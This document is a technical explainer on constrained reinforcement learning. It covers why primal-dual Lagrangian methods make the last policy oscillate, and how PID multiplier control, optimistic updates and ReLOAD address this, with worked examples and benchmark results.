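After 1,000 episodes, both signed totals are zero and both positive-part totals are 200. Half of the episodes follow a policy with twice the allowed cost, and the other half receive zero reward.

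A bound on the positive-part total limits the number of episodes with large violations. If the violations add up to at most 10, no more than 100 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound on the signed total does not limit this number. Even a bound on the positive-part total doesn't guarantee that the last policy nearly satisfies the constraint, because a total of 10 allows a violation of 0.6 in the final episode. Müller and colleagues therefore treat convergence of the current policy as a stronger property than small regret.

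Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two solve a linear programme before every episode, and their positive-part totals grow only as √K over K episodes, so the average per episode goes to zero. The other two use a multiplier, and their bounds also grow as √K but cover only the signed totals.

The linear programme avoids cancellation because, in every episode, it chooses a policy that meets the limit under an optimistic estimate of the environment. The policy's true violation is therefore at most the error of that estimate, which shrinks as data accumulate. A primal-dual policy need not meet the limit under any estimate, because only the history of the multiplier controls the total violation.

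The algorithm needs more computation because it has to solve one of the two linear programmes before each episode. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps per episode, the smaller programme has on the order of 50,000 variables and the larger has 5 million. The multiplier-based algorithm that needs the least computation only evaluates the current policy and updates it.

Efroni and colleagues left open whether multiplier-based algorithms can achieve the stronger guarantee. They suspected that these algorithms really are weaker, because their bounds rely on known convergence guarantees for projected subgradient descent on the dual, and a better result would need better guarantees for that method. Müller and colleagues later answered the question with a regularised algorithm, and they attribute the cancellations in the standard method to oscillation rather than loose analysis.

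### What it takes to deploy the mixture

To get the guarantee as proved, an operator has to draw a new policy from the stored ones before every episode. Suppose that 40% of the stored policies in the two-action example always play A and 60% always play B, and that a company installs one drawn policy on each of 1,000 machines. The fleet's average cost is close to 0.4, but about 400 machines run at two and a half times the limit for as long as they operate. Redrawing before every episode spreads the cost evenly over the machines, but each machine then has to store all the policies.

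Storing the policy from every training round can be trivial or impractical, depending on the policy's size and the number of rounds. A network with a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes, so 1,000 rounds take 4 gigabytes, which a server can easily hold. For a language model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, 1,000 copies take 14 terabytes. Even a small table can need a lot of storage at the round counts in the theorem: a policy for 100 states and 4 actions takes 1.6 kilobytes, but 49 million copies take about 78 gigabytes.

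Storing a random sample of the policies takes less memory than storing all of them, but it adds sampling error. In the 40/60 case, the average cost of a sample of 100 policies typically misses 0.4 by about 0.05, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 2,400 policies. The sample has to be random because, if training moves in a regular cycle, copies saved at fixed intervals can all come from the same point in the cycle.

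Another option is to search the stored policies for one good policy. This fails in the 40/60 case, because the only stored policies that meet the limit earn nothing. When the policies vary more smoothly, one of them may be close to the optimum, but finding it requires estimating each one's cost. With 100 test episodes per policy and a true cost of 0.4, the estimate is typically off by 0.05. Picking the highest-reward policy among those that appear to meet the limit then favours policies whose cost was underestimated.

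### Why averaging the parameters does not work

Averaging the network weights would give a single policy and require storing only one extra copy of the weights, but the guarantee does not cover that policy.

Consider the two-action example with the limit raised to 0.6 and a policy with one parameter, the logit z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that 60% of the policies in training have logit +5, and so choose A 99.3% of the time, and 40% have logit −5. The mixture has an expected cost of 0.599, just within the limit. The averaged logit is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, which gives p = 0.731, well above the limit. The error depends on how decisive the policies are:

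| Logits of the stored policies | Cost of the mixture | Averaged logit | Cost of the averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 0.576 | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| +5 and −5 | 0.599 | 1 | 0.731 |
| +10 and −10 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.881 |
| +20 and −20 | 0.600 | 4 | 0.982 |

When the individual policies are nearly deterministic and most of them choose A, averaging their parameters gives a policy that almost always chooses A. The error is in the opposite direction if the limit is 0.4, with 40% of the policies at logit +5 and the rest at −5. The averaged logit is then −1 and p is 0.269, so the policy is safe but earns about a third less than it could.

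Networks with hidden layers add a further problem, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, the network v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x) outputs x when w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1. Swapping the two hidden units gives the same output, but averaging the two sets of weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Copies from one training run usually have less of this problem, since each starts from the one before.

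### Why averaging occupancy measures needs visit counts

With only one state, averaging the action probabilities is enough: four policies with p = 1 and six with p = 0 average to p = 0.4. With several states, the average has to count a policy more heavily in the states it visits more often. If dₜ(s) is the discounted share of time that πₜ spends in state s, the single policy that matches the mixture is

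π′(a | s) = Σₜ dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) / Σₜ dₜ(s)

In the corridor with two rooms, if 40% of the stored policies always go forward and the others always leave, only the first group reaches room 2. So π′ always goes forward in room 2 and earns 0.36, the same as the mixture. Averaging the action probabilities without weights gives a 0.4 probability of going forward in both rooms and a return of only 0.144.

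In a small problem with known transitions, we can compute dₜ(s) by solving the flow equations. When the states are camera images, the agent may never see the same state twice, and estimating dₜ(s) for every stored policy becomes a hard problem in itself.

Supervised learning can approximate π′ without explicit weights. If each round of training collects the same number of episodes, the pooled data are a sample from the mixture, so each state appears in them as often as the policies visited it. If a new network is then trained to predict the recorded actions, with the step at time t weighted by γᵗ, its best possible fit is π′. But the network may be unable to represent π′, and small errors can lead the agent into states that the data barely cover. The averaged theorem does not bound the error from either source.

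### Why the current policy circles the optimum

The two-action example is simple enough to derive the motion of the current policy exactly. Measure both variables from the optimum, with p = 0.4 + x and λ = 1 + y. The Lagrangian (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ becomes

L = 0.4 − xy

It is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x, so it is called bilinear. A gradient step of size η raises L in x and lowers it in y. If both variables move at the same time, the new values are

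x′ = x − ηy  and  y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, the distance from the optimum grows by a factor of √1.01 ≈ 1.005 in every round. The point also turns by about 5.7 degrees per round, so it completes a loop in 63 rounds and ends it 37% further out. Starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 1:

| Round | p | λ | Distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
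| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.397 | 1.108 | 0.108 |
| 32 | 0.283 | 0.994 | 0.117 |
| 47 | 0.396 | 0.874 | 0.126 |
| 63 | 0.537 | 0.999 | 0.137 |

The cause is a delay, because the gradient for p depends only on λ and the gradient for λ depends only on p. At the start the cost is too high, but the gradient for p is zero at λ = 1. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as p gets back to 0.4. The policy then moves past 0.4, and its cost falls below the limit. The same happens in reverse on the way back.

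The standard training loop updates the multiplier after the policy, so the second equation becomes y′ = y + ηx′. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, so the point moves along a slightly flattened circle. For η = 0.1, its distance from the origin varies by about 5% and never shrinks towards zero.

A smaller step size slows the motion but does not stop it. A loop takes about 2π/η rounds, or 628 for η = 0.01, and with simultaneous updates it ends 3% further out instead of 37%. Decreasing the step size during training does not stop simultaneous updates from moving outward either, because the factor √(1 + η²) is above 1 for every positive η.

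In continuous time the equations become x″ = −x, which describes a mass on a spring with no friction. John Platt and Alan Barr described this analogy in 1988, in work on neural networks with constraints. In their analysis, friction comes from the curvature of the Lagrangian in the variables being optimised. Here the Lagrangian is linear in p, so there is no friction. This is why bilinear problems are a standard test case in the study of games, where one player's gradient steps respond to the other's.

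The Lagrangian lacks curvature in multi-step problems too. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure ρ, so the Lagrangian of every constrained MDP is bilinear in ρ and the multiplier. Policy updates follow a different path from updates to ρ, but they have no curvature in ρ to rely on either.

The spiral eventually stops growing because the probability p must stay between 0 and 1. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, p first reaches 0 after about 280 rounds. It then swings between 0 and about 0.87 roughly every 65 rounds, while λ moves between about 0.57 and 1.5. The deployed policy depends on when training stops, and its expected cost can be more than twice the limit.

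The multiplier returns to almost the same value after each cycle and never reaches its floor of zero, so by the sum at the start of this section the violations over a cycle add up to almost exactly zero. The average of p is 0.4, at the centre of the loop, so the circling does not contradict the averaged theorem.

The circling arises when the optimum lies strictly between the policies that maximise the Lagrangian on either side of λ⋆, so the optimal policy has to randomise. If the limit in the example were 1.2, the constraint would never bind, the multiplier would fall to zero and p would settle at 1. If the limit were 0, any use of A would raise the multiplier and nothing would lower it, so p would settle at 0.

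### Demonstrations in small problems

Lu and colleagues ran NPG-PD on their variant of the two-action example, in which the policy may pick the rewarded action with probability at most 0.3. With the step sizes from the theorem, η₁ = 2 log 2 and η₂ = 2/√T, and T = 1,000, both the shortfall and the violation oscillated.

Each round, the rewarded arm's logit relative to the other arm's changes by 1.39(1 − λ), and the multiplier λ changes by 0.063(p − 0.3). Starting from a uniform policy and λ = 0, the policy picks the rewarded arm almost every time for roughly the first 50 rounds, while λ climbs to about 2. It then picks the other arm almost every time for about 110 rounds, until λ is back near zero, and the cycle repeats. The rewarded arm gets about 30% of the rounds, as the theorem for averaged policies requires, but nearly every individual policy picks one arm almost every time.

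Averaging the parameters would not help here. The logit reaches about +18 in the first part of the cycle and about −40 in the second, and averages roughly −15 over the full cycle. A policy with that average logit practically never picks the rewarded arm and earns almost nothing, compared with an optimum of 0.3.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* reports that NPG-PD again oscillated in both shortfall and violation on Constrained Cliff World, a problem with several steps per episode. An agent on a grid with 21 states and 4 actions has to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. The policy in each of these experiments is a table, so the oscillation cannot come from a neural network too small to represent the right policy.

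Tuning did not remove the oscillation in experiments by Müller and colleagues, who tested six hyperparameter settings for each algorithm on a randomly generated problem with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, and reported the best results. They had to make the reward and the constraint conflict, because two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, which makes the constraint easy to meet. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit for as long as they ran it. A larger learning rate made the oscillation faster but did not change its size, as in the two-action example, where η sets how long each loop takes and the starting point largely sets its width.

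The standard algorithm had lower signed regret than the regularised algorithm that Müller and colleagues propose, but higher positive-part regret. Müller and colleagues conclude from the persistent swings of the standard algorithm's individual policies that its positive-part regret will keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes, although the curves can appear to level off.

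## Does PID control of the multiplier fix the last policy?

PID control usually damps the oscillation, and in the two-action example it makes the last policy converge to the optimum. Nobody has proved convergence for the deep networks used in practice, and benchmark comparisons differ in how much improvement they show over the ordinary multiplier update.

Stooke and colleagues brought PID control, a standard engineering method, to constrained reinforcement learning in 2020. Their controller treats the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit as the error. It computes the multiplier from the current error (the proportional term), the sum of all past errors (the integral term) and the speed at which the error is changing (the derivative term).

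### The ordinary update is integral control

If the multiplier starts at zero and never returns to it, the ordinary update makes it equal to the step size times the sum of all violations so far. This is purely integral control, and it reacts late. As the circling in the previous section showed, the multiplier peaks only when the cost is back at the limit. If the cost follows a sine wave, the multiplier lags it by a quarter of a cycle.

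Stooke and colleagues show this 90-degree lag in a training run with a cost limit of 200 on DoggoButton1, a task for a simulated four-legged robot. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. They describe the lag as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

### How the proportional term adds friction

The derivation extends Platt and Barr's analysis of the undamped spring. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the negative of the return and g(x) the cost minus its limit. For simplicity the constraint is g(x) = 0. In continuous time, the ordinary method is

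dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g  and  dλ/dt = αg

where α is the speed of the multiplier. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + A · dx/dt + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

The matrix A acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, so it resists motion in every direction, x settles at a point that meets the constraint. In the two-action example, A is zero, so there is no friction.

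A proportional term adds βg to the multiplier, so its rate of change becomes αg + β · dg/dt. Since dg/dt = ∇gᵀ dx/dt, the same substitution turns the friction matrix into

A + β∇g∇gᵀ

The new part resists any motion that changes the cost and has no effect on motion that leaves the cost unchanged. In the two-action example, with x now the distance of p from 0.4, the equation becomes

d²x/dt² + β · dx/dt + αx = 0

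which describes a mass on a spring with friction β, so the swings die out.

The derivative term slows the example's swings but does not shrink them. With strength γ and no proportional term, the equation becomes (1 + γ) · d²x/dt² + αx = 0, which describes a heavier mass on the same frictionless spring. In general the term also weakens any friction that A supplies, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. It is meant to act early by raising the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

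### The algorithm

The designer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative, and sets the running sum I and the previous cost C_prev to zero. Each round then has these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its cost C.
2. Compute the violation Δ = C − b.
3. Compute the increase in cost, ∂ = max(0, C − C_prev).
4. Update the sum, I = max(0, I + Δ).
5. Set the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
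6. Store C as C_prev.
7. Update the policy along the gradient (∇R − λ∇C)/(1 + λ).

Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method. The floor on the multiplier keeps the penalty from becoming a reward for cost. The floor on the sum keeps a long compliant stretch from delaying the response to a later violation. Without it, 100 rounds at 0.2 below the limit would bring the sum to −20, and it would then take 100 rounds at 0.2 above the limit to return it to zero. The floor on ∂ lets the derivative term oppose increases in cost without slowing decreases.

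Dividing by 1 + λ in step 7 limits the size of the policy update. At λ = 9, the reward gradient has weight 0.1 and the cost gradient 0.9, instead of 1 and 9 in the plain Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues found that large multipliers could destabilise learning without this rescaling, which they also used for their ordinary Lagrangian baselines. They trained separate value estimators for reward and cost, because a single estimator of r − λc would go out of date whenever λ changed quickly.

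The integral term is still necessary. When the cost is constant and exactly at the limit, Δ and ∂ are zero, so K_I I must equal λ⋆. With K_P = 5 and K_I = 0, the two-action example would settle where 5Δ = 1, at p = 0.6, and stay 0.2 above the limit.

### The two-action example with PI control

Take a policy step of 0.1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0, and leave out the rescaling. The table starts both runs at p = 0.5, with the integral term already at its correct value of 1:

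| Round | p with K_P = 0 | λ with K_P = 0 | p with K_P = 1 | λ with K_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.100 |
| 16 | 0.402 | 1.100 | 0.384 | 1.030 |
| 32 | 0.300 | 0.994 | 0.379 | 0.986 |
| 47 | 0.394 | 0.900 | 0.399 | 0.992 |
| 63 | 0.500 | 1.002 | 0.404 | 1.001 |

Without the proportional term, the run returns to its starting point after 63 rounds. Adding the term multiplies the distance to the optimum by √(1 − 0.1 × 1) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round on average, so the last policy converges without averaging. Rescaling by 1 + λ halves the effective policy step near λ = 1, which raises the factor to about 0.975.

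More proportional gain is not always better:

| K_P | Long-run factor per round | Rounds to shrink the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 458 |
| 1 | 0.949 | 44 |
| 1.9 | 0.900 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 112 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 229 |
| 20 | 1.005 | never |

At K_P = 1.9, the system is critically damped, so it returns to equilibrium as fast as it can without oscillating. Above that value, the proportional term holds the cost close to the limit, so the violations that correct the integral term are tiny and the correction is slow. At K_P = 20, each policy step overshoots to the other side by slightly more than the last. The continuous-time equation does not predict this failure, because it is stable for any amount of friction.

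The algorithm starts with the integral at zero, and the proportional term cannot prevent the first overshoot. With K_P = 1, p climbs from 0.5 to 0.95, returns to the limit after about 35 rounds, and dips to 0.32 before settling. Adding K_D = 5, with the derivative term inactive in the first round, lowers the peak to 0.89.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. The robots ranged from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and hazards often lay on the way to the goal. The main comparison covered four tasks, with cost limits of 25 for PointGoal1, 50 for CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and 200 for DoggoButton1. For each task they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P set to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting.

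Their cost figure of merit sums the positive part of the violation over all training iterations. The proportional term improved this figure on all four tasks when K_I was below about 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, it reduced most oscillations to noise level for K_I above 0.0001. It also achieved combinations of high return and low violation there that the ordinary method did not reach at any K_I.

A large K_I without a proportional term also suppressed the oscillations, but it reduced the return. On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes, and the return ended lower. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, so the agent could learn from reward in every iteration. The derivative term removed the remaining cost overshoot on the same task.

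The figure of merit measures safety during training, so a low total does not rule out a bad last policy. The cost curves are better evidence about the last policy. They show the cost settling near the limit, but the experiments do not include a separate test of the final networks.

The gains were tuned by hand, and good values depend on units. If all rewards are ten times larger, λ⋆ is ten times larger too, and every gain has to grow by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues therefore propose scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, which pulls λ⋆ towards 1. On PointGoal1, this made the learning curves nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

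### What the theory covers

Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis to future work, including how to choose the gains. Their derivation assumes continuous time, exact gradients and an equality constraint, although they note that standard techniques extend it to inequalities. It shows that the proportional term adds friction, but not that the total friction is enough for convergence.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) supplies part of the missing theory. The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the violation g, with weight c, so its gradient multiplies the cost gradient by λ + cg. PI control with K_P = c likewise adds a term proportional to the violation to the ordinary multiplier λ. For equality constraints, the paper proves that the two methods produce the same sequence of parameters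 if their starting points match. For inequality constraints, it proves that they have the same locally stable points.

They conclude that PI control converges linearly (the error shrinks by a constant factor per step) to solutions that satisfy certain regularity conditions, if it starts close enough and the gains are suitable. Their result for an arbitrary starting point needs a convex objective, linear equality constraints and a unique solution. They also show that a large enough proportional gain removes the oscillation near a solution, but that too large a gain makes the problem ill-conditioned and can slow convergence, as in the table above.

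Two conditions keep these theorems from applying directly to deep reinforcement learning. The equivalence requires one gradient step on the policy per multiplier update, but Stooke and colleagues took several. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case. The solution must also be strict, meaning no other feasible parameters nearby are equally good. Even a small table of logits fails this condition, because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

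### A test in which PID control lost most of its appeal

In their last-iterate paper, Ding and colleagues compared PID control with their own methods on a small, randomly generated constrained MDP whose optimal return, computed exactly by a linear programme, is 8.16. They used exact tables, a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1 for every method. The PID curve did not oscillate, but they call its result "highly sub-optimal". Their optimistic method, OPG-PD, reached 8.16.

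The low return is unlikely to be an equilibrium of PID control. Suppose that, in a tabular problem with exact gradients, the policy and the multiplier have both stopped changing. The cost cannot be above the limit, because the sum I would still be growing. If the cost is below the limit, I and the multiplier have fallen to zero, so the policy must already maximise reward. If the cost equals the limit, the policy maximises r − λc. In both cases the policy is optimal for the constrained problem.

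A run can still look settled when it is only slow. With one logit per action, an ordinary softmax gradient and a step size of 0.1, a two-action policy that an early penalty has pushed down to p = 0.01 needs about 530 rounds to climb back to 0.4, even if the multiplier stays at zero. That is half of the 1,060 policy updates Ding and colleagues used for their own methods. Poor gains could have the same effect, since the step size of 0.1 does not determine K_P or K_D. The test covers one problem with one random seed, so it shows that removing oscillation is not enough to make the last policy good, but not how PID control performs when tuned.

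### PI control, optimism and momentum

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, rewrite PI control as a change from the previous multiplier. Leaving out the floors, and with eₜ for the violation in round t,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + K_I eₜ + K_P (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

If both gains equal α, the multiplier changes by α(2eₜ − eₜ₋₁), where eₜ is the current gradient and eₜ₋₁ is the previous one. This is the optimistic update, so an optimistic multiplier update is PI control with equal gains. In the two-action example, the row with K_P = 0.1 uses this update, and it converges about ten times more slowly than the row with K_P = 1.

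The formula also shows when PI control reacts more strongly than the ordinary update. Suppose that K_I = 0.1, K_P = 1 and the previous violation was 0.3:

| Current violation | Ordinary change in λ | PI change in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.040 | +0.140 |
| 0.29 | +0.029 | +0.019 |
| 0.20 | +0.020 | −0.080 |
| −0.10 | −0.010 | −0.410 |

In the third row, the policy still breaks the limit, but the controller lowers the penalty because the violation is falling fast. This keeps the policy from overshooting and becoming too cautious, provided the violation continues to fall.

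Momentum speeds up ordinary training by carrying over part of earlier steps, but it makes oscillations worse when used to update a multiplier. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that standard positive momentum corresponds to a negative proportional gain, so it raises the multiplier more when the violation is shrinking than when it is growing. This may explain the worse oscillations. On a small classification problem with known optimal multipliers, PI control was the only method they tried that found them. Gradient ascent, momentum and Adam did not.

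Noise limits how large the proportional gain can be. On a fairness task with 10 constraints, PI control was unstable without smoothing. With heavy smoothing, it reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for gradient ascent, and the largest violation was around 1.7% for both methods. In reinforcement learning, the cost estimate is even noisier because it comes from a batch of episodes. A gain of K_P = 1 passes the whole estimation error to the multiplier, ten times as much as K_I = 0.1.

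Smoothing reduces this noise but delays the signal. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional term with a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value in each round. In the two-action example with K_P = 1, the same smoothing weakens the damping. The oscillation shrinks to 0.992 of its size each round instead of 0.949, so it takes about 290 rounds instead of 44 to shrink tenfold. The delay matters less when K_I is small and each cycle lasts longer.

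### Comparisons with the ordinary update

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They compared fixed multipliers, gradient ascent and PID control on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two cost limits per task and 10 runs per setting. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed from task to task and sometimes between the two limits on the same task. On Walker2d with a limit of 25, the two automatic methods earned almost the same return, 3,128 and 3,132, but one had a mean cost of 22.6 over the last 5% of training and the other 29.8.

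Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, so their result is weak evidence about well-tuned controllers. With these gains, a cost 100 above the limit adds only 0.01 to the multiplier through the proportional term. The smallest non-zero K_P in the four-task comparison by Stooke and colleagues was 250 times larger, even after adjusting for their scaling costs down by a factor of 10. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common one in practice, so the study is better evidence about the results a typical user gets.

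*Sauté RL* used much larger gains, K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. PID control and the Lagrangian version of TRPO earned the same reward, 2.91. PID control had a lower mean cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was higher, 83 against 64. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods even after substantial tuning. Like the ordinary update, the controller responds only to the mean cost.

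Work from 2026 treats PID control as a baseline to improve on. *CSPO* (2026) says it reduces oscillation but adds hyperparameters. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says, citing an earlier study, that it lacks guarantees and often fails to beat gradient ascent. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that estimates unknown influences on the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary update and PID control are both, in form, special cases of this method, which outperformed them in simulation.

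Spoor and colleagues also point out that results vary so much between runs that a method can meet the limit on average while individual runs break it. They ask whether designers should train against a stricter limit than they need, and whether to deploy the best policy found during training instead of the last one.

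## Do optimistic updates make the last policy converge?

Optimistic updates make the last policy converge in the two-action example, and there are proofs of convergence for finite problems where every value is known exactly. With neural networks, optimistic updates dampen the oscillation, but in the main benchmark the final policies still exceeded their cost limits on average.

### The optimistic step

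An optimistic step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This equals the current gradient plus its most recent change, so it assumes that the gradient will change by the same amount again. The idea goes back to a 1980 paper by Leonid Popov. Constantinos Daskalakis and co-authors used it in 2018 to train generative adversarial networks, which consist of two networks trained against each other.

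In the two-action example, the gradient is 1 − λ for the policy and p − 0.4 for the multiplier. With step size η, the optimistic updates are

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η [ 2(1 − λₜ) − (1 − λₜ₋₁) ]

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η [ 2(pₜ − 0.4) − (pₜ₋₁ − 0.4) ]

The policy update is an ordinary step that uses 2λₜ − λₜ₋₁ as the multiplier. If λ has just risen from 1.00 to 1.01, the policy trains as if λ were already 1.02. The multiplier update likewise uses a forecast of the cost, which removes some of the delay that causes the circling.

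The ordinary gradient is always at right angles to the line from the current point to the optimum. A step along it follows the tangent of a circle and ends slightly outside that circle. As the point moves round, the gradient turns with it, and the change in the gradient points towards the centre. Adding this change pulls the step inward. The table starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 1, with η = 0.1 and an ordinary first step:

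| Round | p | λ | Distance from the optimum | Distance with ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 1.0000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 1.0100 | 0.1005 | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.4980 | 1.0200 | 0.1000 | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.4950 | 1.0296 | 0.0995 | 0.1015 |
| 16 | 0.3963 | 1.0931 | 0.0931 | 0.1083 |
| 32 | 0.3144 | 0.9931 | 0.0859 | 0.1173 |
| 63 | 0.4732 | 1.0044 | 0.0734 | 0.1368 |

In round 2, the inward correction is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which moves p directly towards 0.4. After the first few rounds, the distance to the optimum shrinks by 0.5% per round, while ordinary simultaneous steps increase it by 0.5%. The point still circles the optimum about once every 62 rounds as it moves closer.

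For small step sizes η, the distance shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 per round, so halving η makes convergence about four times slower. Reducing the distance tenfold takes about 46,000 rounds with η = 0.01, 454 with η = 0.1 and 108 with η = 0.2. Above η = 0.577 the optimistic method also spirals outward. PI control with a proportional gain of 1.9 needed only 22 rounds for the same reduction at a step size of 0.1, because its gain can be set separately from the step size.

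### Is one optimistic player enough?

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier's updates optimistic does not guarantee convergence, although it would let the policy keep using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their counterexample, one player takes optimistic steps and the other takes ordinary ones. The iterates circle as they do in the two-action example, and for every positive step size their distance from the optimum eventually grows.

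With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of only about 1.00005 per round, so it takes about 13,600 rounds to double. On a plot, this looks like a steady cycle.

The proof assumes that both players move at the same time. In the standard training loop, the multiplier update instead uses the cost of the new policy, and one optimistic player is then enough for convergence in the two-action example. The distance shrinks by the same factor of 0.995 per round as when both players are optimistic and move simultaneously. For small steps, the effects roughly add up. Moving simultaneously increases the distance by a fraction η²/2 per round, and each optimistic player reduces it by the same fraction.

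Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that their result may be connected to the lack of a last-iterate guarantee for PID control, which modifies only the multiplier update. But PID control measures the current policy's cost before it updates the policy, so the counterexample does not apply to it directly.

### The ReLOAD theorem

ReLOAD, short for Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent, makes both players optimistic. Its theory treats the constrained MDP as a game over occupancy measures:

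max over ρ, min over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a) − λ (Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) − b) ]

Here ρ must satisfy the flow constraints, and b is the limit on the normalised cost. A solution is a saddle point, a pair (ρ⋆, λ⋆) at which neither player can gain by changing only its own variable.

Each player uses optimistic mirror descent, which follows the optimistic gradient but penalises moving far from the current point. With a squared-distance penalty, the update is an ordinary gradient step. With a KL divergence penalty, it multiplies each probability by an exponential factor, as the natural policy gradient does. Earlier convergence results typically used the same penalty for both players. Moskovitz and colleagues extend them to players with different penalties, because the KL divergence suits probabilities and the squared distance suits a multiplier.

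With optimistic updates, the current primal-dual pair provably converges to a saddle point without averaging if a saddle point exists, the penalties are strongly convex (curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the step size is below 1/(2L). Here L is the largest ratio between a change in the gradient and the move that caused it.

For constrained MDPs they set L to 1 and conclude that any step size below 1/2 works. This holds only if the costs are small enough. With one constraint, L is the length of the vector of all costs c(s, a). For a problem with 100 state-action pairs that each cost 1, L is 10, so the safe range is step sizes below 0.05. Rescaling the two-action example so that A costs 10 and the limit is 4 makes L equal to 10, and the iterates spiral outward at a step size of 0.1.

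ReLOAD's convergence is consistent with the scalarisation fallacy. As the multiplier settles at λ⋆, the penalised reward stops changing, and many policies maximise it. ReLOAD reaches one that solves the constrained problem because the policy and the multiplier converge together.

The theorem has two gaps. The first is that it gives no convergence rate. A second theorem gives a geometric rate, in which the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but only for problems with curvature in the variables. The Lagrangian has no curvature because it is bilinear in ρ and λ, and Lu and colleagues accordingly list ReLOAD's rate as unspecified. The two-action example still converges geometrically, so the missing rate is a limitation of the proof.

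Second, Müller and colleagues object that the proof concerns a hypothetical algorithm whose updates nobody can compute efficiently. Each round optimises over all occupancy measures that satisfy the flow constraints, which requires one variable per state-action pair and the transition probabilities. In their last-iterate paper, Ding and colleagues describe a variant that avoids projecting onto this set and converges at a geometric rate. It still searches over occupancy measures, while most reinforcement learning algorithms search over policies.

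### From occupancy measures to networks

The practical version of ReLOAD updates the policy directly. Let qₖ(s, a) be the expected penalised return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy πₖ. The update multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of a step size times (2qₖ − qₖ₋₁), then normalises. The theorem does not cover this update because the return is not concave in the policy, and Moskovitz and colleagues list the lack of theory for it as a limitation.

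Deep networks need two further changes. First, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the current batch of sampled states. A gradient stored from the last round would refer to different states, because each round uses a different batch.

Using the same states for both estimates can reduce the error in the combination 2qₖ − qₖ₋₁. If the two estimates have independent errors of equal size, the combination's error is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large. If they have the same error because they share the same states, the combination's error equals that shared error.

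The second change is a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the policy. On a two-state problem with a small network, the method failed to converge without it. The final distance from the saddle point also rose sharply with the average error of the value estimates.

That two-state problem resembles the two-action example. Reward and cost are the same quantity, and the agent may take the rewarded action at most half the time. With exact tables, ReLOAD converged while the ordinary method kept oscillating. With a network, ReLOAD greatly reduced the oscillation but left some noise. Averaging the ordinary method's network parameters failed, for the reasons given earlier.

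### How an average over seeds hid the oscillation

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The ordinary method's learning curves looked stable when averaged over several random seeds, but a single run swung between walking upright, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but wasn't walking.

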